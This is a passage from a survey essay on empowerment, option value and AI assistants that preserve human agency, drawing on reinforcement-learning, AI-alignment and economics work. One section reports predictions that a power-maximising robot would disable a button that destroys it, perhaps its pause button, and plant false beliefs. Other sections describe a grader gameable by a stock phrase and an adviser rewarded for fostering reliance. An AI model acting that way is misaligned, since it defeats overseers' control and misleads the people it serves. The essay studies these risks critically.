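A disturbance can also affect what the agent observes. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to control two chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly. One was the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection. The other was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts and thin films of liquid. They used five levels of entropy bonus and trained ten agents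 at each level, without noise. They then added noise to the agents' observations and measured

(cost with noise − cost without noise) / cost without noise.

A moderate bonus made the agents more robust in both systems. Larger bonuses continued to help in the Lorenz system, but in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, agents trained with the largest bonus were less robust than those trained with a moderate one.

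The bonus shrank to zero over the first quarter of training, so for the remaining three quarters every agent had the same objective and none was rewarded for varied behaviour. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues found that the agents that became more robust generally had smaller neural network weights, which limit how much an action can change when an observation changes slightly. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, the weights grew again at the largest bonus, and robustness fell. Policy smoothness is a plausible explanation for both results, and it has little to do with how many futures an agent can reach.

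Their measure of robustness is also relative. An agent whose cost rises from 10 to 13 scores 0.3, while one whose cost rises from 20 to 22 scores 0.1, although the first agent still has the lower cost. A designer would need to know both the score and the cost.

### Rewarding room to manoeuvre

Policy entropy is only an indirect measure of the futures an agent can reach. Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, test a more direct one by adding empowerment to the reward of a navigating robot. To keep empowerment finite, they imagine adding the same tiny amount of noise in every state. This contributes the same constant everywhere and leaves the logarithm of the volume that the robot can reach. They count only the places it can reach without a collision. The reward is

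r = (closeness to target) × ln(c × reachable volume),

where closeness falls from 1 towards 0 with distance, and c sets how cautious the robot should be.

Suppose that two positions are equally close to the target, but the robot can reach a volume of 8 from one and 2 from the other. The ratio of their rewards is about 1.5 to 1 with c = 10, and 3 to 1 with c = 1. With c = 0.5 the reward at the second position is zero, so a smaller c makes the robot more cautious. If the volume fell to 1 with c still at 0.5, the second factor would be negative, and getting closer to the target would lower the reward. A robot with a small c might therefore stay away from a target in a tight space.

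The reachable volume depends on speed as well as position, because a drone flying fast towards a wall has fewer ways to avoid it than one hovering at the same spot. Daubt and Redder estimate the volume by simulating 150 short flights from the drone's current state. They recommend looking ahead for as long as the robot needs to stop from its top speed. Every simulated flight may end in a collision if the robot looks much further ahead than that, and the robot gets little warning if it looks ahead for a much shorter time.

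In a simple maze, a robot with the ordinary reward took a short, narrow path and often collided, while one with the empowerment reward took a longer, wider path. Daubt and Redder then tested drones on 100 maps with obstacles of varying width.

| Reward | Success | Average time to clear the obstacle (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 6.56 |
| Empowerment, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 |
| Empowerment, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 |
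| Empowerment, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 |

The most cautious drone also spent 86% less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle than the ordinary one. The choice of maps could explain the difference between 82% and 89%, but the difference between 82% and 99% is too large for that. However, training the drones again might have produced different results, and Daubt and Redder did not compare their reward with other safety methods. The ordinary drone's only penalty for crashing was that its episode ended, so an explicit penalty for flying close to walls might have worked as well, with less computation.

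### Conditions for the link

Keeping options open makes an agent more robust only if failure lowers the agent's measure of its options. Policy entropy meets this condition in the fenced grid, where the agent has fewer actions available beside the cliff. It fails the condition in Zhang and colleagues' bad state because the agent can still choose any action, even though every action has the same result. Empowerment would be zero in that state and one bit in the good state, so an agent seeking empowerment would choose the good state. A designer who uses policy entropy can correct for this by ending the episode at failure, forbidding actions that lead to failure, or raising the penalty along with the temperature. Daubt and Redder build the condition into their reward by excluding places that the drone can reach only by crashing.

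The task must also leave room for error. A pendulum is safest when upright, where it also has the most freedom, so maximising entropy moves it towards safety. A quadrotor in trouble may have only a narrow range of actions that will save it, and a bonus for varied actions then makes it less safe. A designer could reduce the bonus in such states, but would have to know which states those are.

Spare options help little if the agent can no longer control which one it gets, as in the scrambled Hall. When the random errors in the pendulum task were as large as the motor's full strength, the agent avoided failure only 66% of the time, even at the best temperature.

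Finally, the required level of performance must be low enough for the agent to meet it while keeping extra options open. The most cautious drone took about a second longer than the ordinary one, which may be acceptable for a delivery but not in a race. A hopper that stands still is very robust at staying upright but useless if it is required to hop.

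## Keeping other people's options open

A drone that keeps away from walls protects its own room to manoeuvre. A designer can also build an assistant that protects someone else's.

To help a person, an assistant usually has to know what they want, which it commonly infers from their actions. This can fail if the true goal isn't among those the assistant considers, or if the person acts less rationally than the assistant assumes. An assistant that increases the person's options doesn't have to guess their goal, and it leaves the decision to them. For example, if heavy boxes block a hallway, a robot could move the boxes instead of carrying the person to wherever it thinks they are going.

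### Clearing the way

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in a small grid where blocks hemmed in a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. One assistant inferred the goal from the person's moves. The other tried to raise the person's empowerment, which it estimated by simulating 1,000 random trajectories and counting the different results. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

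| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers the goal from every square in the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Raises the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so the assistant never corrected its mistake. The empowerment assistant always succeeded but took longer. If a designer can list the likely goals correctly, inferring the goal is better.

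Calculating empowerment was too slow for experiments with real people, so Du and colleagues replaced it with the variance of the states that random actions lead to. In a video game where people land a spacecraft, an assistant using this measure learned to stabilise the craft, and people landed it more often. But variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Two landing spots ten metres apart have a variance of 25, while eleven spaced evenly over the same distance offer far more choice but have a variance of 10.

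*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead uses effective empowerment, the mutual information between what a person does and what happens later. The paper argues that this measure helps people reach the states they want, rather than all states. Its method can also learn the measure in larger environments. The drawback is that the measure makes people with fixed habits seem to have few options, as it does for the agent that always takes the first action in the Hall.

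### Assistants built from language models

A programmer typing boilerplate makes few choices, because the next line is easy to predict. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) therefore trained coding assistants to write the predictable text and stop where it becomes hard to predict. Their method, Empower, cuts an existing program at a random point and has a language model estimate the probability of the text that follows. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose total probability is above a threshold. Suppose the next four tokens, or fragments of text, have probabilities 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The running product is 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.41, so with a threshold of 0.8 the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

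A choice cannot carry more information about the future than its own entropy, so a predictable token gives the programmer little empowerment. An unpredictable token may also give little, because a variable's name can be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does. Empower leaves uncertain choices to people whether or not those choices matter.

Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants with another language model acting as the programmer. Empower raised that model's success rate on hard coding problems by an average of 192% over a baseline that learned to copy human-style code. They then had 18 people try two assistants without knowing which was which, and 78% preferred the one trained with Empower. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and they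 deleted less of the code they had accepted from it. But the other assistant had no extra training and wrote suggestions about twice as long. People may have preferred the Empower assistant just because its suggestions were shorter or because it had been trained on similar problems.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses effective empowerment to measure the capability of the agents themselves. A high score means that an agent can influence its environment, not that it gives its user more influence.

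*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tested existing assistants on six behaviours that support people's control over their own decisions, and found low to moderate support. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding the manipulation of users' values, so an overall score can hide an important weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied preference models, which guide the training of assistants by scoring replies on how much people are likely to prefer them. These models sometimes favoured a potentially disempowering reply, such as one that settles a question of values for the user, over an available alternative without that problem. The paper proposes making empowerment an explicit part of the training signal. But its automated grader sometimes rated identical advice differently only because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". An assistant trained on such ratings might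 learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) shows how rewarding an assistant for approval could reduce a person's power even if the assistant only gives advice. In the model, ε is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. A message that encourages reliance moves ε closer to 1, and people who rely on an adviser more also give it more approval. Oberman measures the person's power by the value they can guarantee themselves whatever the adviser says. In the simplest example, the person would always choose a worthwhile task if left alone, but the adviser can direct them to an easier one, so the value they can guarantee in each round is 1 − ε.

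Suppose encouraging reliance lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1 now but raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in each later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, fourteen later rounds add a total of 0.097 and fifteen add 0.102. An adviser that maximizes discounted approval therefore never encourages reliance in fifteen-round conversations but does in sixteen-round ones. Starting each conversation afresh can remove the incentive, and a fixed cap on ε limits how much control the person can lose. Neither reverses harm already done. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not describe any real assistant. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own.

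Advice can change what people want as well as what they do. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that changing people's intentions could be easier for an assistant than fulfilling them. They conclude that designers should make preserving people's agency a separate objective. That requires a measure of agency that doesn't depend on what a person currently wants.

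### How many goals a person could attain

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) build such a measure from possible goals. A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which dinner is ready. The robot considers many goals for each person and forms no belief about which one the person has. For each goal, though, it needs a model of how the person would act if they had it.

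The first step is to measure how well the person could attain a goal g from state s. This capability, C(s,g), is 1 if g already holds and 0 if everything ends without it. Otherwise

C(s,g) = γₕ × expected C(s′,g),

where s′ is the next state and γₕ is a discount factor. With γₕ = 0.99, a goal that the person will certainly reach in ten steps has a capability of 0.90.

Heitzig and Potham derive the general form from axioms. Capability must depend only on the probabilities of what will happen. It must be 0 exactly when the person cannot reach the goal, and 1 only when the goal already holds. Until the goal holds, capability must rise continuously with the capabilities of the possible next states. A next state that two situations share must not affect how they compare. These axioms also allow other averages, such as the square root of the expected C². Heitzig and Potham say they chose the ordinary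 average for simplicity.

The second step combines all of a person's goals into individual power:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s,g)^ζ,

where the sum is over goals and ζ is greater than 1. Here the axioms determine more of the formula:

- The goals' labels don't matter, a gain in any capability raises power, a goal with the same capability in two states doesn't affect how they compare, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. This requires a sum over goals in which every goal has the same formula.
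- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power, so the formula must curve upwards.
- Delaying all goals equally does not change how states rank, so the formula must be a power of C.
- Power in two independent situations adds up, which requires the logarithm. A person who can choose among four rooms and, separately, between two meals has 2 + 1 = 3 bits.

The second requirement expresses a preference for reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0. One questionable result is that a robot would increase a person's power by changing their chances of attaining two goals from 50% each to 90% for one and 10% for the other, which is bad for someone whose actual goal is the second.

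*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses the same measure but allows γₕ = 1 and doesn't count the person's current state as an attained goal. With these conventions, ζ = 2, and one goal for each of the thirteen rooms, a person behind each door has the following power.

| Door | Capabilities above zero | Individual power | Empowerment |
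|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Four goals at 1 | log₂ 4 = 2 | 2 |
| Lottery | Eight goals at 1/8 | log₂(8/64) = −3 | 0 |
| Corridor | One goal at 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 | 0 |

The Lottery now ranks below the Corridor because the measure penalises the Lottery's three bits of uncertainty. With ζ = 1 this penalty would disappear and the two doors would tie, as they do under empowerment. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to some goal, so that individual power is never negative. If the current place counts as one more goal, still without discounting, the ranking stays the same, with the Hall scoring 2.32, the Corridor 1 and the Lottery 0.17.

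### Adding up people, moments and chances

The third step combines everyone's individual power into

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI(s)),

where the sum is over people and ξ is positive. Suppose that ξ = 1 and one person is in the Hall while another is in the Lottery. Their terms are 2⁻² = 0.25 and 2³ = 8, so P = −log₂ 8.25 = −3.04. Giving the person in the Hall unlimited power would raise P only to −3. Moving the person in the Lottery to the Corridor would raise it to −0.32.

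Part of this follows from axioms like those for goals. The formula must be symmetric between people, rise with each person's power, and rank two states without regard to people who are equally powerful in both. Adding a person with unlimited power must change nothing, which stops very powerful people from dominating the total. The exponential form follows from two more conditions, that delaying every goal equally leaves rankings unchanged and that moving power from a stronger to a weaker person raises P. Heitzig and Potham could replace the last condition with a rule that some losses to one person cannot be made up by any gain to an equally powerful person. When there is only one person, the outer logarithm makes power add up across independent situations.

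The value of ξ determines how strongly the formula protects a person's last choice. Suppose everyone has one bit, a choice between two goals. With ξ = 1, no gain in one other person's power can justify removing someone's choice. But gains to two others can justify it if each goes from one bit to three, since the sum then falls from 1.5 to 1.25. To protect a person's last choice against any gains to k others, ξ must be at least log₂(k + 1), which is about 20 for a million people. The axioms do not determine ξ, so someone has to decide how many people's gains can outweigh one person's last choice.

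The fourth step combines different times and chances:

L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηP(sₜ)))^ρ],

where the sum runs over the present and future moments t, γᵣ is the robot's discount factor, and E averages over what might happen. Two bits of power now and two later are better than one now and three later. With η = 1 and no discounting, their sums are 0.5 and 0.625, and a smaller sum is better. Similar axioms narrow the choice but still permit formulas that are neutral towards unevenness or even favour it. Heitzig and Potham choose positive η and ρ because they want the robot to avoid large swings in human power and to reduce uncertainty.

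Finally, the robot chooses each action with probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the value of L it expects after the action, averaged in a way that also penalises uncertainty. With β = 5, an action that is one bit better is 32 times as likely. Under this rule, called soft maximisation, the robot usually picks a good action but not always the best one. Heitzig and Potham prefer it because their measure probably misses some aspects of power, which a robot might damage if it pushed the measure as high as possible.

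### What such a robot would do

The objective has had one small test. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) used an earlier version of it in a grid where a locked door separated a person from their goal. The robot did not know the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Moving out of the way is impressive because the robot received no separate reward for it. But the test involved only one person, so it cannot show whether the objective is fair between people, and it did not compare the robot with one that maximised empowerment.

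They derive other behaviour from simple models. Suppose that a robot decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. An empowerment-maximising robot would offer as many as possible. With individual power, the best number is about

k = (e^βₕ − 1)/(ζ − 1),

where βₕ measures how reliably the person chooses. With βₕ = 3 and ζ = 2, the robot offers 19 options. Heitzig and Potham conclude that it would avoid overwhelming people, but this person would pick the intended option only 53% of the time. With five options they would succeed 83% of the time, yet their measured power would fall from 2.4 bits to 1.8. A designer who wants people to get what they choose would need a larger ζ.

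The robot also has a reason to ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and γₕ = 0.99, their capability is 0.89 when the robot obeys at once and 0.96 when it asks them to confirm. Asking a second time would lower their capability slightly because of the delay and the risk of a mistaken answer.

Other predictions are less welcome. In most cases the robot would let people pause it but would disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. If it considered itself very useful, it might disable the pause button too. It might give people false beliefs about one another when those beliefs would help them coordinate. It might gain more power than it gives, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also take power from some people to give it to others.

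Heitzig and Potham note that the robot would do these things only when they increased aggregate human power, so it is unclear whether they are undesirable. This defence is weak because it assumes the measure is right, and they chose soft maximisation partly because the measure may be wrong. They also warn that training could give the robot a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, which would let it overestimate how much power people have.

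Another problem is dependence on the robot, since the measure counts a goal as part of a person's power even if the person can attain it only with the robot's help. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it might at any time start acting at random, or even start reducing people's power. The robot would then have a reason to help people manage without it.

### Influence without attainment

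Empowerment and individual power agree about the Hall, but maximising the easier one can still fail to raise the other. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show why by introducing a quantity between them, goal revelation. It is the mutual information between a person's goal and the sequence of states that follows, or how much an observer could learn about the goal from what happens.

If people usually attain their goals, an observer can guess that a person wanted whatever they got, and will usually be right. What happens must then carry information about the goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues turn this into a lower limit, or floor, with Fano's inequality, a standard result relating errors in guessing to missing information. For N equally likely goals, no two of which can both be attained, goal revelation is at least

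log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^I/N.

Here h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The floor is zero if e is above (N − 1)/N. The full chain is

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment.

The second inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does. The third holds because empowerment is a maximum over every way the person could act, including the way they do act.

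With four goals, one for each room of the Hall, all the quantities in the chain equal two bits. In the noisy Hall, where each action leads to the intended room 70% of the time, goal revelation and empowerment both fall to 0.64 bits. With ζ = 2, individual power is log₂(4 × 0.49) = 0.97 bits, and the guaranteed minimum for goal revelation is only 0.19 bits. Raising individual power therefore raises this minimum, which may be well below the actual revelation.

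The guarantee does not hold in the other direction. In the first counterexample, a person has four possible goals and three steps. One robot policy blocks all four goals but lets the person flip one of seven switches, or none, on each step. This gives 8³ = 512 possible sequences and nine bits of empowerment. The other policy freezes the switches and unblocks the goals. The person can then go to any of the four goals on any of the three steps, or to none, which gives 13 sequences and 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment chooses the first policy, although nobody wants what the switches do. Adding more switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

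In the second counterexample, a person has two goals and attains whichever they pursue 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, they end up in the same failed state whichever goal they pursued. An observer who sees the result learns 0.9 bits about the goal on average. Now suppose the interface is rewired so that pursuing either goal produces the other, like a heater with its hot and cold buttons swapped. The observer still learns 0.9 bits, because reaching either goal still reveals which one the person was pursuing, but the person never gets what they want. A measure can detect this fault only if it depends on whether the person attained the goal they were pursuing.

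The second counterexample holds only if the person keeps acting as before. Someone who noticed the swap could press the other button and succeed 90% of the time again. A robot that uses individual power will therefore rate the rewired interface lower only if its model of the person includes the confusion. If the robot wrongly assumes that people will work out any interface, it will rate the rewired one as highly as the original.

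Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 random one-step situations, with eight actions and five outcomes, each of which was a goal. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. When situations were compared in groups of 50, the one with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of groups. The setup favoured agreement between the measures because it had no useless switches or swapped goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures is a safe objective on its own. They propose calculating a second floor from logs to monitor systems in use, and warn against training a system on it.

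### People the assistant does not serve

An assistant that protects one person's options can still reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this with Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes, each containing an assistant, its user and a bystander. The user and the bystander each walk to their own goal, which then reappears somewhere else. Yang and colleagues trained assistants either to raise the user's empowerment over the next three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it, and neither objective included the bystander.

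They define bystander disempowerment as

(bystander's empowerment with a random assistant) − (bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant),

with empowerment added up over an episode. Here empowerment means effective empowerment. The table shows how often this difference was positive, with 100 random layouts for each row.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise user's empowerment | Trained to infer user's goal |
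|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One assistant, which could only push boxes, stopped on the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so when the bystander tried to move near the user.

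The last row suggests that the objective matters more when an assistant can do more. Yang and colleagues think that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and stopped them. The other assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to stop the bystander. If this is right, the 27% figure depends partly on how the assistant estimated empowerment.

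The percentages also depend on the comparison with a random assistant. An assistant that leaves a trapped bystander alone counts as disempowering them because a random one would sometimes have moved the box. Some people would call that a failure to help, not a harm. The layouts began with the user hemmed in by boxes, so the percentages do not estimate how often real assistants would cause such problems. They do show that an assistant can reduce a bystander's control even when none of its goals concern the bystander.

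An obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's and maximise the total. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 layouts in which people had to collect a key before entering their goal. The assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also collected more reward, but the user collected significantly less.

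An equal sum still lets an assistant take a bystander's last choice if the user gains enough. Suppose the user and the bystander each have one bit, and an action would give the user three more bits but leave the bystander with none. The sum rises from two bits to four, so the assistant acts. With Heitzig and Potham's aggregate and ξ = 1, P falls from 0 to −0.09, so the assistant would usually refrain. Yang and colleagues tested only the equal sum. Both rules also require the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which it may not know about strangers in a crowded room.

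## How economists value flexibility

An assistant that weighs one person's options against another's needs some idea of what an option is worth. Economists have worked on this since at least 1939, when George Stigler compared two designs for a factory. As Shachter and Mandelbaum (1996) explain in *A Measure of Decision Flexibility*, the first design could reach the lower cost, but its cost depended heavily on an uncertain quantity, such as demand, while the second design's cost depended on it less.

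Suppose the first plant makes a unit for 8 when demand is normal and 14 when demand is unusually high or low, while the second, more flexible plant makes a unit for 10 when demand is normal and 11 when it is unusual. If the forecast is that demand will be unusual with probability p, the average costs per unit are 8 + 6p and 10 + p, so the flexible plant is cheaper only when p is above 0.4.

Shachter and Mandelbaum call this robust flexibility, because the second plant handles surprises without anyone making a further decision. With adaptive flexibility, somebody commits to a plan, observes what happens and then decides how to react. Most later theory concerns adaptive flexibility.

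### Waiting to learn

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper, asked when to develop land that nobody can restore afterwards. Suppose developing a valley is worth 16 now or 14 one period later. Keeping it wild is worth 0 or 30 with equal probability, perhaps depending on whether its plants yield a valuable drug. The owner learns which after one period.

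An owner who ignores the coming news develops the valley now, because that is worth 16 and the wild valley is worth 15 on average. An owner who expects the news can wait, then keep the valley wild if that turns out to be worth 30, or develop it for 14 if the wild valley turns out to be worth 0. Waiting is then worth (14 + 30)/2 = 22 on average.

The chance to learn raises the value of waiting from 15 to 22. This difference of 7 is the quasi-option value. If D is the value of developing later and W the value of keeping the valley wild, it equals

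E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W]).

Quasi-option value can never be negative, because an owner can always ignore new information. Calculating it involves averaging a maximum over possible facts, while POWER averages a maximum over possible goals. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that the prefix "quasi" distinguishes it from an older "option value", which depends on dislike of risk and can be negative.

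If the owner learns nothing by waiting, the flexibility adds no value. Waiting is still worth 15, and the owner should develop now. News also adds no value if it can't change the decision. If the wild valley were worth either 14.5 or 15.5, the owner would keep it wild after either report, and waiting would again be worth 15.

The value of unreliable news lies between that of no news and that of perfect news. If a survey identifies the wild valley's true value with probability a, an owner who waits and follows the survey can expect 7 + 15a. This exceeds 16 only if the survey is right more than 60% of the time.

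Irreversibility does not always favour caution. According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, policy costs can be irreversible too, as when money goes into equipment with only one use. A government that delays buying filters for a polluted lake can still spend the money on something else, but the lake may be permanently damaged in the meantime.

The valley example also assumes an all-or-nothing choice. When an owner can decide how much land to develop, the prospect of learning more later does not always favour developing less now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it favours developing less in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people strongly resist trading benefits in one period for benefits in another.

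### Investments as options

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to firms, in what economists call real options theory. A financial call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that could build a factory has a comparable right to pay the building cost and receive an asset of uncertain value. If the firm can't recover the cost afterwards, building uses up that right.

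Fisher sets out their basic model, in which a factory makes one unit a year forever. Suppose it costs 90 to build, the interest rate is 10%, and the product sells for 10 this year. From next year the price will be either 15 or 5 permanently, with equal probability. The factory's expected income is worth 10 + 10/0.1 = 110 today, so building now yields an expected profit of 20.

If the firm waits a year and the price rises, the factory's income is worth 165 and the profit is 75. If the price falls, the income is worth 55 and the firm doesn't build. The average profit is 37.5, or 34.1 after discounting for the year's delay, so the firm should wait. It should build at once only if the factory costs less than about 64, even though its expected income is worth 110.

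More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If next year's price will be 18 or 2, waiting is worth 49.1, while building now is still worth 20. If the price is certain to stay at 10, waiting is worth only 18.2, so the firm builds immediately. A government that left the original uncertainty in place would have to offer a permanent subsidy of about 26 to get the firm to build immediately. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* concludes that stable, credible policy may encourage investment more than tax incentives or lower interest rates. The arithmetic supports this for a firm that is able to wait, but field data are needed to show how many firms behave this way.

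Fisher thought that Dixit and Pindyck's option value was the same as the quasi-option value. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), which builds on work by Mensink and Requate, shows that they can differ. In the valley example, the best plan with learning is worth 22, and the better choice between developing now and never developing is worth 16. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the difference, 6, while the quasi-option value is 7. Fisher's argument holds only when waiting is the better choice even without learning, but without learning this owner would have developed the valley.

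Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The news is worth 7 to an owner who has already decided to wait. An owner should pay at most 6 for the ability to wait, because the alternative is to develop now and collect 16.

### Menus and future tastes

The valley's owner is unsure about the world. A person can also be unsure what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus, from each of which the person will later pick one item. He represented the value of a menu A as

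V(A) = Σ max u(x,s),

where the sum is over possible future tastes s, the maximum is over the items x in the menu, and u(x,s) is the utility of item x to someone with taste s.

Suppose a diner will have one of two tastes but doesn't yet know which. Under the first, fish has a utility of 3 and steak 1. Under the second, fish has a utility of 0 and steak 4. A menu's value is the utility of its best dish under each taste, added together. A menu with only fish is worth 3 + 0 = 3, one with only steak is worth 1 + 4 = 5, and one with both is worth 3 + 4 = 7. Adding a soup with a utility of 2 under either taste doesn't help, because the diner would always prefer one of the other dishes. If the diner knew their taste in advance, the longer menu would be worth no more than its best dish alone.

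Kreps began with preferences and derived the formula from them. The formula fits a person's choices between menus if those choices meet two conditions. First, the person must consider a menu at least as good as any part of it. Second, if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding the same items to any larger menu that contains the original must bring none either.

The formula doesn't show how likely each taste is. A diner may want steak on the menu because they will probably feel like it, or because they rarely do but would be very disappointed to go without it then. Preferences between menus may not show that the person is averaging over tastes either. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, prove that any preference satisfying the first condition could also belong to an extreme pessimist, who judges each menu by how much they would like its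 best item under the taste that suits that menu least. So someone who likes long menus may be reasoning like the robust planners who prepare for the worst model.

### Freedom for its own sake

Under Kreps's formula, an item that the person would never choose is worth nothing. Sen questions this in *Freedom of Choice* (1987). If a consumer loses access to every basket of goods except the one they were going to buy, standard economic theory implies that they are as well off as before. Sen argues that they may have lost something important, because choosing can itself be part of a good life. For example, a person who is fasting eats no more than one who is starving, but could eat. If the food disappears, the fasting person can no longer fast, even if they never intended to eat.

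Sen distinguishes how much freedom a person has from how much that freedom contributes to their well-being. Losing an unwanted option can reduce a person's freedom without reducing its contribution to their well-being. Whether it also reduces that contribution is an ethical question.

One way to include the loss is to treat "x chosen from menu S" as a different outcome from "x chosen from menu T". But this weakens a basic test of rationality, which is that someone who picks an item from a long menu should still pick it from a shorter one that contains it. Sen imagines a reader of *The Times* who would refuse to read it if the government banned every other newspaper. Once the menu is part of the outcome, a change of mind like this never counts as inconsistent.

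If freedom matters in itself, one might want to measure it without asking what people prefer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking menus this way:

- Two options give more freedom than either one alone.
- All menus with a single option give the same freedom.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared one, doesn't change how they compare.

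The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms orders menus by their number of options. Foster (2010) gives a short proof in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*. The menus {a} and {c} give equal freedom by the second axiom, so adding b to each makes {a, b} and {c, b} equal by the third. Likewise, {b} and {d} are equal, so adding c to each makes {b, c} and {d, c} equal. Any two pairs therefore give equal freedom, and the argument extends to larger menus. The first axiom then ranks every larger menu above every smaller one.

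Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the counting rule naive. Empowerment gives the same ranking when each action has only one possible result, so it has the same main weakness: it ignores how different the options are. For a commuter who can travel by train, in a red car or in a blue car, the counting rule says that the train alone and the blue car alone give equal freedom. They remain equal when the red car is added to each, so a train and a car give no more freedom than two cars that differ only in colour.

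An obvious fix is to give more credit to options that differ more from one another. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, van Hees (2004) examined several ways to measure these differences and found that each led to an impossibility result, in which reasonable requirements contradict one another.

Foster attributes the problem mainly to the second axiom. Weakening the other two allows only a few more rankings, such as one that counts options only up to some limit. An alternative is to list the preferences a person might plausibly have. One menu then gives at least as much freedom as another if, under every preference on the list, its best option is at least as good as the other menu's best option. If no preference on the list depends on colour and some favour trains, a train and a car give more freedom than two cars of different colours.

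This rule often gives no answer. For example, it can't rank the train alone against a car alone, because some commuters prefer the train and others prefer the car. Kenneth Arrow's solution was to assign probabilities to the possible preferences and average over them, much as Kreps's formula does. Foster notes that if every possible order of preference is equally likely, the result can be the counting rule. Counting therefore looks most reasonable when nobody knows anything about what people want. Someone who knows that commuters rarely care about colour should use that knowledge, although this still gives no value to the options that Sen's fasting person declines.

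### What flexibility costs

The most direct drawback of keeping options open is delay. In an example from Traeger, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or 0 with equal chances, so starting now yields an average profit of 1. An owner who waits to learn the return will invest only if it is 4, so the average profit is 3/2 times a discount factor β for the delay. Waiting is more profitable than starting now only if β is above 2/3.

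Keeping an option open can also cost money. If the owner must pay wardens more than 6 to guard the valley while waiting, the owner should develop it now. Stigler's flexible factory has a similar cost, since in the example above each unit costs 2 more when demand is normal.

Adding an option can also make a menu worse. Suppose a dieter values a salad at 3 and a cake at 1, but knows they will give in to the cake if it is available. A menu with only the salad is worth 3, and a menu with both is worth 1. Preferring the smaller menu violates Kreps's first condition. Later theorists extended the formula by giving some future tastes a negative weight, so that an item that appeals only to those tastes lowers the menu's value.

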